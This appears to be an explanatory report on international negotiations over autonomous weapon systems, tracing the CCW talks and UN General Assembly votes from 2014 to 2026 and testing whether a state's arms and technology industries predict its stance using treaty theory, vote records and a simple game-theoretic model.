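# How national industrial strengths predict state positions in AI arms control talks

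## What are states negotiating over, and in which forums?

In arms control, states use treaties or shared promises to limit the weapons they build and how they use them. Since 2014, governments have argued over whether to extend arms control to autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Most of that argument has taken place in Geneva among the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, such as landmines and blinding lasers. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. More recently, governments have also begun to discuss rules for military AI as a whole and for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

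Reporters who cover the talks often explain the split between countries by what those countries make. An Agence France-Presse report in Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), contrasted around 100 governments that wanted binding rules with "big arms-producing nations like the US, Russia and Israel". This explanation is plausible, but testing it requires knowing exactly what the governments disagree about and what effect a refusal has in each forum, since a refusal can block the talks in Geneva but not at the UN in New York.

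### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body with a formal role in looking after the laws of war, defines autonomous weapon systems as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention" after a person has activated them (ICRC, 2022). UN guidance, as the legal news service Jurist summarises it, gives a nearly identical definition.

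A small armed drone can operate under different degrees of human control. A pilot can watch the camera feed, pick a target and fire. Software can spot vehicles and mark them on the screen, while a person may still approve each strike. The software can also fire by itself while a supervisor watches and can call it off, which is roughly how some warships defend themselves against missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to react. Finally, a person can do no more than switch the system on and send it towards an area, where the software attacks whatever matches its target profile. The ICRC definition covers only the last two arrangements. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC worries that users of the last kind of weapon probably will not know who or what it will hit, or when and where.

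This definition does not require AI. It covers munitions that circle until they detect a radar signal and then dive on the source, which armies have owned for decades. The description in The Japan Times (2021) of AI-powered weapons that use facial recognition is therefore too narrow. The choice of definition matters considerably to a country that already makes such weapons. An agency report in Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021), reserved "fully autonomous" for weapons with no human-operated kill switch. A treaty using that definition would not cover the supervised ship's gun, while one using the ICRC's definition would have to address it.

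Differing definitions probably also explain some of the disagreement about how common the weapons are. The ICRC's 2026 paper describes them as already a reality and spreading fast. The Associated Press was more cautious in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reporting that activists say drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but that no widespread rollout has happened.

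### What the rules would contain, and whether they would bind

Governments disagree about content and about form, and it is easy to run the two together.

Governments and campaigners have taken three broad positions on how to regulate autonomous weapons. Some have wanted to ban them all. The two-tier approach, which now has the most support, would ban those that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law and regulate the rest, for instance by limiting the kinds of target, the area and the length of time for which a system may operate. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive, and take precautions. The third position is that existing law is enough. Russia argued this at the 2026 conference, according to Jurist, while most of the participating governments replied that the drafters of the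 laws of war never had automated targeting decisions in mind.

States that accept the two-tier approach still have to negotiate which weapons belong in the upper tier, where they would be prohibited. A government can accept two tiers in principle and put almost nothing in the upper one. The hardest case is weapons that target people rather than tanks or missiles. Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty, wants to prohibit them outright.

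The dispute about form is over whether to adopt a binding instrument, which creates legal duties for the states that join it, or a political declaration, which does not. A government that thinks existing law suffices has no reason to want a treaty, but governments that see value in a new document can still disagree about whether it should be binding. In 2022, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly proposed a set of principles and good practices, according to the document list kept by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will. Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador and others submitted a paper calling for a legally binding instrument. A country's endorsement of two tiers therefore does not by itself show its view on a treaty.

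### How each forum decides

The CCW dates from 1980 and is a framework to which states add protocols, each on one type of weapon. Its parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. Between these meetings, a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, debates and drafts text on autonomous weapons. Despite the group's name, most participants are diplomats speaking for their governments.

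All of these bodies decide by consensus rather than by vote, so a single objection from any of the 128 parties is enough to block a proposal. A protocol that did pass would bind only the countries that ratified it, so the United States or Russia could in principle let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and stay out of it. Their preference for blocking it suggests that they expect the treaty to hurt their interests even as non-members, perhaps through pressure on allies or a stigma on the weapons. This is an inference, since the governments themselves tend to argue in terms of law and military need.

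The UN General Assembly has 193 members, more than sixty of which have not joined the CCW, and it decides by majority vote. Its resolutions on weapons are not binding, but they can open treaty negotiations, as the Assembly did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the nuclear-armed states boycotted. The majority has so far declined to use that power on autonomous weapons. The 2025 resolution, which 156 states supported, only encouraged governments to hold further exchanges, and Stop Killer Robots complained that the text was modest and tried not to get in the way of the expert group in Geneva. Some states could therefore support it easily, because a yes vote did not commit them to negotiate or to accept any rule.

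Summits have even looser rules. The Netherlands and South Korea convened the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023, and further summits followed in 2024 and 2026. A separate series, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, deals mainly with civilian AI. In both series, governments choose whether to endorse a text that creates no legal duties. One country cannot stop others from endorsing it, and a refusal may be visible only from the list of signatories.

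### The talks from 2014 to 2025

The CCW parties took up the subject in 2013 with a very light mandate, asking their chair to convene an informal meeting "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). Such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The review conference of December 2016 created the expert group (United Nations, *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference*, 2016). The group's main product in its first years was a list of eleven guiding principles, which all the parties endorsed.

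The next review conference, in December 2021, was the first real chance to move from talks to negotiating a treaty, but Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any movement towards binding measures, according to The Japan Times. Switzerland read out a joint statement of disappointment on behalf of sixteen states (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2021). The signatories included Germany, Italy, Sweden, the Netherlands, Norway, Brazil and South Africa. All of them have arms industries of some size, which does not fit easily with the idea that producers simply oppose rules. The conference did agree that the expert group should "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022). The mandate also allowed the group to take the existing CCW protocols as an example, which gave supporters of a treaty some hope.

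Supporters then began to organise outside the CCW. In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica called for the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, as the ICRC noted that year. In November, the meeting of the parties in Geneva gave the expert group a stronger mandate for 2024 to 2026. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) sets out this mandate, which was to formulate, again by consensus, the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording let governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted a declaration work on the same text, each assuming that it could win the argument about form later.

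The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, managed this with a "rolling text" that he revised from session to session. The text was divided into boxes, each covering one part of a possible instrument. Much of the debate concerned single phrases, such as how to describe the human role; one candidate was "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start negotiations on the basis of this text, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) described as a highlight of the session. By the March 2026 session, more than 70 states took that position, Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

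The wider CCW did not run smoothly despite progress in its expert group. The annual meeting of the parties in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, which they could do only because they had agreed beforehand on a shortened format.

The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026, when it adopted its final report by consensus, according to in den Bosch's statement to the committee preparing the review conference ([UN transcript](#)).

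In that record (United Nations, 2026), he described the report as the close of three intensive years. Another United Nations transcript, from the last evening, shows that Turkey had agreed to join the consensus only on a stated understanding about the set of elements. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons and affirms the need for human control over them. According to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*, campaigners objected that it omits weapons designed to strike people, and accused the United States, Russia and their allies of weakening it during the week. The ICRC (2026) responded more favourably in its working paper on the draft, welcoming the elements as a fair record of where governments had converged while asking for several critical additions.

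### The Seventh Review Conference

The report left the expert group's next steps to the parties, who had to decide them at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two proposals made before the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end. A protocol in the CCW is a treaty, so both proposals would have settled the dispute about form at the outset. By the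 middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The talks required consensus, so the support of 98 of the 128 parties, which would have easily won a majority vote, had no formal weight. Supporters could either soften the text until nobody objected or leave without a mandate, and they softened it. The talks ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law is enough. The final text kept Schialer's two years but dropped the commitment to a protocol.

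Accounts differ over who was responsible. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) named Russia, and Jurist named both the United States and Russia. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduced a Swissinfo report that singled out the United States among several opponents. These accounts can all be true, because one objection is enough to block a proposal, and other governments that dislike it can let the loudest opponent take the blame. The last night is therefore good evidence about the governments that spoke against a treaty mandate, but rather poor evidence about those that stayed quiet.

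The mandate for 2027 and 2028 instructs the expert group to "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, whereas the previous mandate called only for elements of one. The group is to draft the substance first and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a legally binding instrument. That description seems more exact, since a mandate to draft a text of undecided legal force is not yet a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A diplomat who attended told Agence France-Presse that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that one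 was still possible.

The outcome also leaves open whether weapons that target people should be prohibited and how much human control the regulated weapons would require. When the group makes its recommendation on legal force, the same parties will decide under the same rule, so any government that objected to a treaty mandate in 2026 can object to the treaty in 2028.

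## Why would a country's industries shape its negotiating position?

The best-developed account of how industries shape diplomacy comes from research on environmental treaties, where governments also bargain over rules that cost some countries far more than others. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), the political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta tried to predict a country's position from only two factors, how badly the pollution harms it (ecological vulnerability) and how much it would have to spend to comply (abatement cost). They expressed abatement cost as a share of national income to compare large and small economies fairly.

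Sprinz and Vaahtoranta sorted countries into four groups by rating each one high or low on how badly it suffers from the problem under negotiation and how much it would pay to comply with rules. They expected pushers, which suffer badly and can comply cheaply, to demand strict rules, and draggers, which suffer little and would pay heavily, to resist them. They expected intermediates, which suffer badly but would also pay heavily, and bystanders, which have little at stake either way, to take positions in between.

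### How well the theory did on pollution

They tried the scheme on the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and on the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, under which European states promised to cut the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain by at least 30 per cent. They measured vulnerability to ozone loss partly by skin-cancer rates, and vulnerability to acid rain by estimates of how much acid European ecosystems could tolerate.

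According to *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 2002), the predictions largely held for ozone. For acid rain, only the pushers behaved as expected, while the other three groups mostly did little. There were exceptions for ozone too. The data classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations.

They also found that governments accepted stricter limits when the cost of replacing ozone-destroying chemicals fell. In both cases, countries whose firms had cleaner technology to sell favoured stricter rules. An industry can therefore push its government towards a treaty, as some chemical companies eventually did on ozone, as well as away from one.

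Later tests on climate change gave the theory weaker support. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe one by Rowlands (1995), who sorted 24 countries into three expected kinds of behaviour and found that 11 acted as predicted. Guessing would get about eight right. *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement*, an undergraduate thesis (Schuster 2018), sorted countries into four groups and found exact matches about a third of the time, compared with about a quarter for guessing, and rough matches about two thirds of the time. Climate is probably an unfair test, because cutting carbon affects nearly every part of an economy and economists disagree on how to estimate the cost. The ozone treaty covered only a short list of chemicals from a few companies. Weapons are more like ozone in that respect, though secrecy also makes costs hard to estimate.

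### What counts as harm and cost for weapons

For a weapons rule, the counterpart of ecological vulnerability is the harm that a government fears from the weapon in other hands. The counterpart of abatement cost is whatever the country would give up by accepting the rule, including military use, sales and jobs. The four groups then look like this:

| | Fears little harm from the weapon | Fears much harm from the weapon |
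|---|---|---|
| **Has little to give up** | Bystander: a state with no arms industry, far from any likely war | Pusher: a state with no arms industry whose neighbours or local armed groups could get the weapon |
| **Has much to give up** | Dragger: a leading maker whose enemies lag well behind | Intermediate: a maker whose enemies make the weapon too |

Harm here means the harm officials believe their country faces, and that belief can change while the facts stay the same. West Germany reversed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s after Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered. With autonomous weapons, most governments are guessing about harm they have not yet suffered, so their beliefs can change even more easily.

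Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's two axes miss one important difference between ozone and weapons agreements. The chemicals a country releases thin the ozone layer over its own people as well as everyone else's, so it gains a little by cutting them even if no other country does. A country's own missiles don't normally endanger it, so it benefits from a weapons rule only to the extent that the rule binds those it fears.

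### From a company to a country's statement

A theory that industries shape negotiating positions has to explain how a company's interest becomes a government's position. The most obvious route is through jobs and exports. A firm that would lose its market knows what a ban would cost it, while the people the ban would protect are scattered and mostly do not know it would protect them. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, predicts that when an agreement's costs fall on a few groups, those groups will have special influence over whether it wins approval.

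This route may be weaker for autonomous weapons than for landmines. A ban leaves a landmine maker with nothing to sell, but under most versions of the two-tier approach, a company whose drones can fire with or without a person's approval could keep selling them with the approval step switched on. Firms whose systems already keep a person in charge might even gain, like the sellers of cleaner technology. But the affected industries could extend well beyond arms. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states do not want arms control to limit the civilian uses of dual-use technology. Governments with large commercial drone or AI sectors may worry about this even if they export few weapons.

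Industry can also shape a country's position through expertise. Few diplomats can judge whether a particular air-defence missile involves "context-appropriate human judgment and control" without help from the engineers and officers who know the missile. In a producer state, those people mostly work for the defence ministry, its laboratories or its suppliers. Putnam observes that the group with the greatest interest in an issue usually holds the most extreme position on it. His example is American policy on the Law of the Sea, where the Defense Department cared most about sea-lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. If each department sets the national position on its own subject, the result is a package that no other country will accept. Letting the defence ministry write the negotiating instructions on autonomous weapons would have much the same effect.

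However, experts do not always defend the status quo. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas credits a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with shaping how strict the ozone rules were and how soon they came. States with no weapons industry have few specialists of their own and probably rely on the ICRC and campaigners, whose advice favours a treaty. If expert advice is the main way industry shapes a country's position, the size of the industry matters only because it affects who briefs the delegation.

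Governments may also refuse a rule on a weapon they do not make, because they might want it in ten years. This motive should be strongest while nobody knows how useful the weapon will be. It would lead a country with a growing technology sector to resist even if it exports nothing relevant, and it would show up more often as a preference for delay or voluntary principles than as open opposition. But it can explain almost any refusal after the fact, so it is testable only if researchers specify beforehand which countries could realistically develop the weapon, for instance by looking at their AI research or military drone programmes.

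### Bargaining at home and abroad

All three routes treat the government as if it had a single view, but governments are often divided. In 1985 Britain's Department of the Environment was willing to sign the sulphur protocol, but Margaret Thatcher overruled it, according to *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*. The department and Thatcher disagreed even though Britain's industries were the same for both.

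Putnam's account of diplomacy as a two-level game is the standard way to think about how domestic interests shape a country's negotiating position. A negotiator bargains with foreign governments and also with the ministries, legislators and interest groups at home who must approve any deal. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval at home the win-set. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Approval can be formal, as in the US Senate, where 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty, but it need not be democratic. In 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a treaty that limited navies. The idea therefore covers Russia and China as well as the United States, though outsiders know much less about whose approval is needed in those two countries.

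A group that would lose little if the talks failed has little reason to compromise, and the more such groups a country has, the smaller its win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. For officials in a country that leads in a weapon, failure means things go on as they are. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a text on autonomous weapons has to fall inside the win-sets of all 128 parties, so the smallest one limits what the text can say.

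Small win-sets are also useful to negotiators. During the Panama Canal talks, President Carter warned Panama's leader that further American concessions would endanger approval in the Senate. A delegation in Geneva can similarly claim that its military would never accept a ban, and other delegations cannot easily tell whether this is true. Statements about military or industrial necessity are therefore weaker evidence of a government's motives than they appear.

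Putnam's main example, a 1978 economic summit in Bonn, suggests how a state's position might change. West Germany agreed there to a spending programme that its finance ministry and central bank opposed. Officials in the chancellor's office and the economics ministry had wanted the programme but could not win the argument at home until foreign governments demanded it too. A producer state whose foreign ministry wants a treaty and whose defence ministry does not could change its position in the same way, even if its industry stayed the same. Historians have not fully accepted the model. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archives from the Vietnam talks to challenge it.

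### Threats, norms and blocs

Realists would object that governments care above all about security against possible enemies and build arms industries for that reason. Countries under threat therefore tend to have both large arms industries and a dislike of limits, so industry can seem to cause the dislike when the threat partly explains both. Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions*, a classic statement of the realist case, criticises Western leaders for trying to build security on institutions instead of a balance of power. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* describes, without endorsing, a related view that arms control agreements merely reflect what powerful states already want to do. By her count, states have concluded about 225 such agreements since 1713, so realists have to explain why states make them at all.

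One answer is that states often use arms control negotiations to advance their own competitive agendas, as the historian John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again* summarises rules he has since proposed for American diplomats, including that Washington should avoid limiting technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. If governments behave like this, a country's position depends on its lead over its rivals rather than the size of its industry. Two countries with equally large industries could take opposite positions because one is ahead, and a leader would probably become more open to limits as rivals catch up.

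Security concerns can also prevent agreement, independently of lost sales. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is inspection, because enough access to prove that a state is keeping its promise may also reveal how to attack it. They write that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections in the 1990s because it believed the United States would exploit them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered only large warships, which states could count through ordinary spying. Autonomy depends mostly on software, and two identical drones may differ only in whether the code requires a person's approval. If Coe and Vaynman are right, states with military secrets can be expected to resist any autonomous weapons treaty that would need inspectors to read that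 code, even if they would accept one without inspections.

The easiest way to separate the effect of threat from that of industry is to look at countries that have one without the other. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the votes on the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted in favour, three voted against, and 15 abstained, including Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. The Baltic states have little arms industry and border Russia or its ally Belarus, so their abstention fits the realist explanation much better than the industrial one. Brazil exports arms and has few nearby enemies, so we would expect it to resist a treaty if industry decides its position and to feel free to support one if threat does. It was one of the seven states that asked for a draft protocol in 2027.

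Scholars of norms and identity would add that some governments support or oppose a rule because of what they think is right, or because of how they see their country. On this view, Austria might push for a treaty because it sees itself as a champion of humanitarian law, and Russia might resist one because it sees itself as a great power that others have no right to bind. Norms can grow out of diplomats' arguments, but the public's moral views may matter too. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, asked respondents whether they reject lethal autonomy as morally unacceptable. If norms drive positions, a country should take much the same side on landmines, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons whatever it manufactures, whereas if industry drives them, its position should vary with the product. The strongest evidence for norms is a producer's support for a rule that really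 is costly to it.

Bloc loyalty, the habit of voting with allies or patrons, can also shape a country's position. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), a study that used UN votes to place AI models politically, found 2,104 General Assembly resolutions that the United States opposed while China and Russia (or earlier the Soviet Union) voted in favour. They include texts on poverty, Palestinian statehood and keeping weapons out of space. The space resolution also welcomed a draft treaty that China and Russia had written. A country's vote on such a text may reflect its view of the sponsors as much as its view of the subject.

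The clearest sign of bloc loyalty on autonomous weapons would be a state that votes with its patron despite having no industry of its own to protect. Mali was one of only four states to vote against the 2023 resolution, with Belarus, India and Russia. It has no significant autonomous weapons industry, but its military government depended on Russian fighters. A year later Mali was no longer among the states voting against, which suggests that this kind of loyalty is not very stable, or that small missions do not always vote carefully. Bloc loyalty should also make allies with very different industries vote alike, whereas industrial interests should make them split.

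### A small model

A simple calculation helps show how industry and threat interact. Let H be the harm a state fears from its rivals' autonomous weapons, r the share of the rivals' capability that a rule would bind, and C the value of the capability the state itself would have to give up. Compared with having no rule, the state gains r × H and loses C, so it should accept the rule when r × H is larger than C. The size of the state's industry affects C, and the threats that realists emphasise affect H.

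A producer with H = 10 and C = 5 refuses a rule that binds only a fifth of its rivals' capability (r = 0.2), because it would gain 2 and lose 5. It accepts if the rule binds nine tenths (r = 0.9), because it would gain 9 and lose 5. Its break-even point is r = 0.5. Only the behaviour of others differs between the two cases. A state with the same fears but almost nothing to give up, say C = 0.1, accepts at r = 0.2 and would still accept at r = 0.02. With C at zero, it accepts at any r. Such states are sincere in their support, but because they would accept even if the rule barely bound anyone else, a producer could learn very little from 98 of them about whether its rivals would be bound.

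So far we have taken r as given, but it depends on which states join the treaty. Suppose that two producers, A and B, mainly fear each other. B holds 70 per cent of the capability that A fears, states that would join any treaty hold another 20 per cent, and groups that no treaty can reach hold the last 10 per cent. The shares are the same for the capability that B fears, with A holding the 70 per cent. Each then faces r = 0.9 if the other joins and r = 0.2 if it does not. A state that stays out keeps its own weapons and still benefits from the limits on the others.

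| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −3, B: 9 |
| **A stays out** | A: 9, B: −3 | A: 2, B: 2 |

A does better by staying out of the treaty whatever B does. If B joins, A gets 9 by staying out and 4 by joining. If B stays out, A gets 2 by staying out and −3 by joining. The same is true for B, so both stay out and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by joining. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler (2015) use in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle* to describe arms races in new technology. They think states can escape it by matching each other's behaviour, because weapons take long enough to develop that each side has time to respond. Another way out is a treaty that takes effect only once both A and B have ratified it. Neither could then benefit from the other's restraint without joining, so each would choose between 4 with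 the treaty and 0 without it, and join.

Neither solution works if C is large enough. With C = 12, a producer loses 3 even when its rival joins, so it would rather race. Dickow and colleagues call this deadlock and argue that the United States and the Soviet Union were in it over missile defence until the mid-1960s. Scientists then persuaded officials, first in Washington and later in Moscow, that a race in missile defence would undermine the nuclear deterrence on which both countries relied. A 1972 treaty allowed each side a few land-based interceptors at two sites. The United States had proposed limits despite being ahead in the technology, which goes against Maurer's rule. In return, parallel talks limited the long-range missiles that the Soviet Union was building. The United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty in December 2001. In terms of the model, officials had changed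 their estimates of H and C, and later changed them back.

Inspection makes things harder still because it can raise both r and C, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Suppose that without inspectors, so much cheating would go unseen that a rule covering both producers effectively binds only 40 per cent of the feared capability. With H = 10 and C = 5, the rule is worth 4 − 5 = −1. Now suppose that inspectors raise r to 0.9 but expose enough secrets to push C up to 9.5. The rule is then worth 9 − 9.5 = −0.5, so the state refuses it with or without inspectors.

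The model leaves out norms, loyalty and, more seriously, allies. Estonia has little to give up itself, but if it relies on American weapons for its defence, it also loses something when a rule binds the United States. Estonia's C should probably include part of the United States' C.

We can predict the position of a state with little to lose, directly or through an ally, from its own circumstances, but producers' positions depend on one another. When a major producer refuses, it lowers r for its rivals and gives them a better reason to refuse. The objections of the United States and Russia in November 2026 are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence that large industries oppose treaties. Either government may be refusing mainly because it expects the other to, and we cannot tell from its vote alone what it would do if the other accepted.

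## How is a country's position measured, and what do the records show?

Researchers determine a country's position from its recorded votes in the UN General Assembly, the views it sent to the Secretary-General in 2024, its statements in Geneva, and the position monitor, a country-by-country database that Automated Decision Research keeps for Stop Killer Robots. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the monitor listed 127 states in favour of a binding instrument, and in November Stop Killer Robots counted 98. These totals cover different sets of states and different questions, so they do not show that support fell within a year.

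### Two votes a year

The Assembly has taken up a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Members normally vote on each resolution twice, once in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 members, and again a few weeks later in the plenary, the full Assembly. People often confuse the two counts. The 156 votes for the 2025 resolution, for example, were cast in the committee.

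The United Nations' verbatim record, *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), names the states that opposed the first resolution. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) names the opponents of the second, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the opponents of the third. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the number of yes votes for late October 2026.

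| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2023, plenary | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024, First Committee | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2024, plenary | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025, First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
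| 2025, plenary | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026, First Committee | 163 | – | – | – |

Yes votes in committee fell from 164 to 156 and then recovered, while those in the plenary rose from 152 to 166 and stayed there. Attendance explains most of this variation. Between 167 and 184 states voted on each occasion up to 2025, and 90 to 93 per cent of them voted yes each time. In 2024 the plenary recorded five more yes votes than the committee, which the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Four of those five had already voted yes in committee the year before. Small missions miss votes, sometimes by accident. In 2023, for example, the Gambia told the secretariat afterwards that it had meant to vote in favour.

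A change of a few votes in the total means very little, and the 163 yes votes in 2026 don't show whether the United States and Israel voted no again. Records of how each country voted are more useful, but even these positions can be unstable. Burundi abstained in committee on 6 November 2025 and voted against the same text on 1 December.

### What a yes vote commits a state to

The resolutions are mild. In the operative part of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the UN General Assembly encourages further exchanges, puts the subject on the next year's agenda, and asks the CCW parties to finish the expert group's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The preamble notes the Secretary-General's call for a binding instrument but does not endorse it.

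In 2023 the United States voted for the resolution, but its delegate said in the same meeting that the time was not right to start negotiating a binding instrument and that the country would not support a parallel process outside the CCW. In 2025, after a change of government, it voted against the resolution. Its vote changed, but it did not want treaty talks in either year.

India voted no in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted yes in 2025. If a yes counts as 1, an abstention as 0 and a no as −1, India's average over the three years is 0. China's average is also 0, because it abstained every time. The average therefore doesn't show that India's position changed.

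Votes on single paragraphs are a better guide. Any member can request one, and in November 2025 states asked for separate votes on eleven paragraphs of the resolution. The United Nations record of these votes shows that the paragraph on future negotiations passed by 135 to 5, with 13 abstentions, which looks like a drop of 21 from the 156 who supported the whole text. But only eight states voted for the resolution and then abstained on this paragraph: India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea. Another fifteen, mostly African and small island states, recorded no vote on the paragraph at all. (Nicaragua and Poland did the reverse, and supported the paragraph while abstaining on the whole, which is why the numbers do not simply subtract.)

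In the same record, the United States voted for seven of the eleven paragraphs, including one affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons and another expressing concern about an arms race. It voted against the four that noted the call for a treaty, welcomed the consultations held in New York, looked ahead to negotiations, and kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda. At least on paper, it objected to the process and its likely result rather than to the description of the problem, a distinction that a roll call on the whole text does not show.

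### Why states abstain

Human Rights Watch observed that many states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained were investing heavily in military AI. This fits China, Israel and Turkey, but not Fiji or Nicaragua, which also abstained.

Iran gave four reasons for its abstention in 2023, and none was an industrial interest. It said that the text did not define autonomous weapons, human rights belonged in another forum, the preamble mentioned an event that had excluded some states, and the expert group should be limited to CCW members. A government may give procedural reasons to cover a strategic one. But if a coder treats every abstention as half a vote against, Iran's complaint about drafting counts the same as another state's worry about its drone programme.

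The threat from Russia cannot by itself explain the eastern European abstentions of 2024, although they seemed to fit the realist explanation, because the threat was there throughout while the votes changed. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine had all voted yes in committee in 2023, when Russia was already at war with Ukraine. In committee in 2025, the three Baltic states and Romania voted yes again, Poland abstained, and Ukraine recorded no vote.

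The text did change between 2024 and 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) notes that the 2024 resolution mandated talks in New York that would include all states for the first time. The 2025 resolution did not repeat this. Some states that abstained in 2024 may therefore have objected mainly to moving the subject out of Geneva, where the consensus rule protects them. Threat could still be the underlying reason. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained on the 2025 paragraph about future negotiations, as one would expect of governments that will accept harmless language but not a step towards a treaty. Estonia and Poland, though, voted for that paragraph. The evidence for threat is weaker than the 2024 vote alone suggested.

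### Coding what governments write

Governments can explain their positions in written submissions, whereas a vote only lets them choose yes, no or abstain. In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, and his 2024 report printed the replies. Two studies have tried to turn these texts into data.

The legal scholar Rangita de Silva de Alwis (2026) coded 45 submissions on seven points: whether the state insists on human control, wants a new binding instrument, supports regulation short of a treaty, calls for new prohibitions, raises ethical concerns, prefers a particular forum, and mentions algorithmic bias. The numbers of states given here are converted from percentages. Forty of the 45 emphasised human control, and 40 supported some kind of legal or regulatory framework. Thirty wanted a binding instrument, five more would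 support one on conditions, and twelve opposed it or thought it premature. On prohibitions, 29 preferred to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, 11 wanted a comprehensive ban, and three rejected any prohibition.

The near-unanimous support for human control overstates how much countries agree. Russia's submission also accepted that humans should have control over autonomous weapons, but left the forms and methods of that control to each state. A country recorded as supporting human control may therefore want a strict international standard or reject one.

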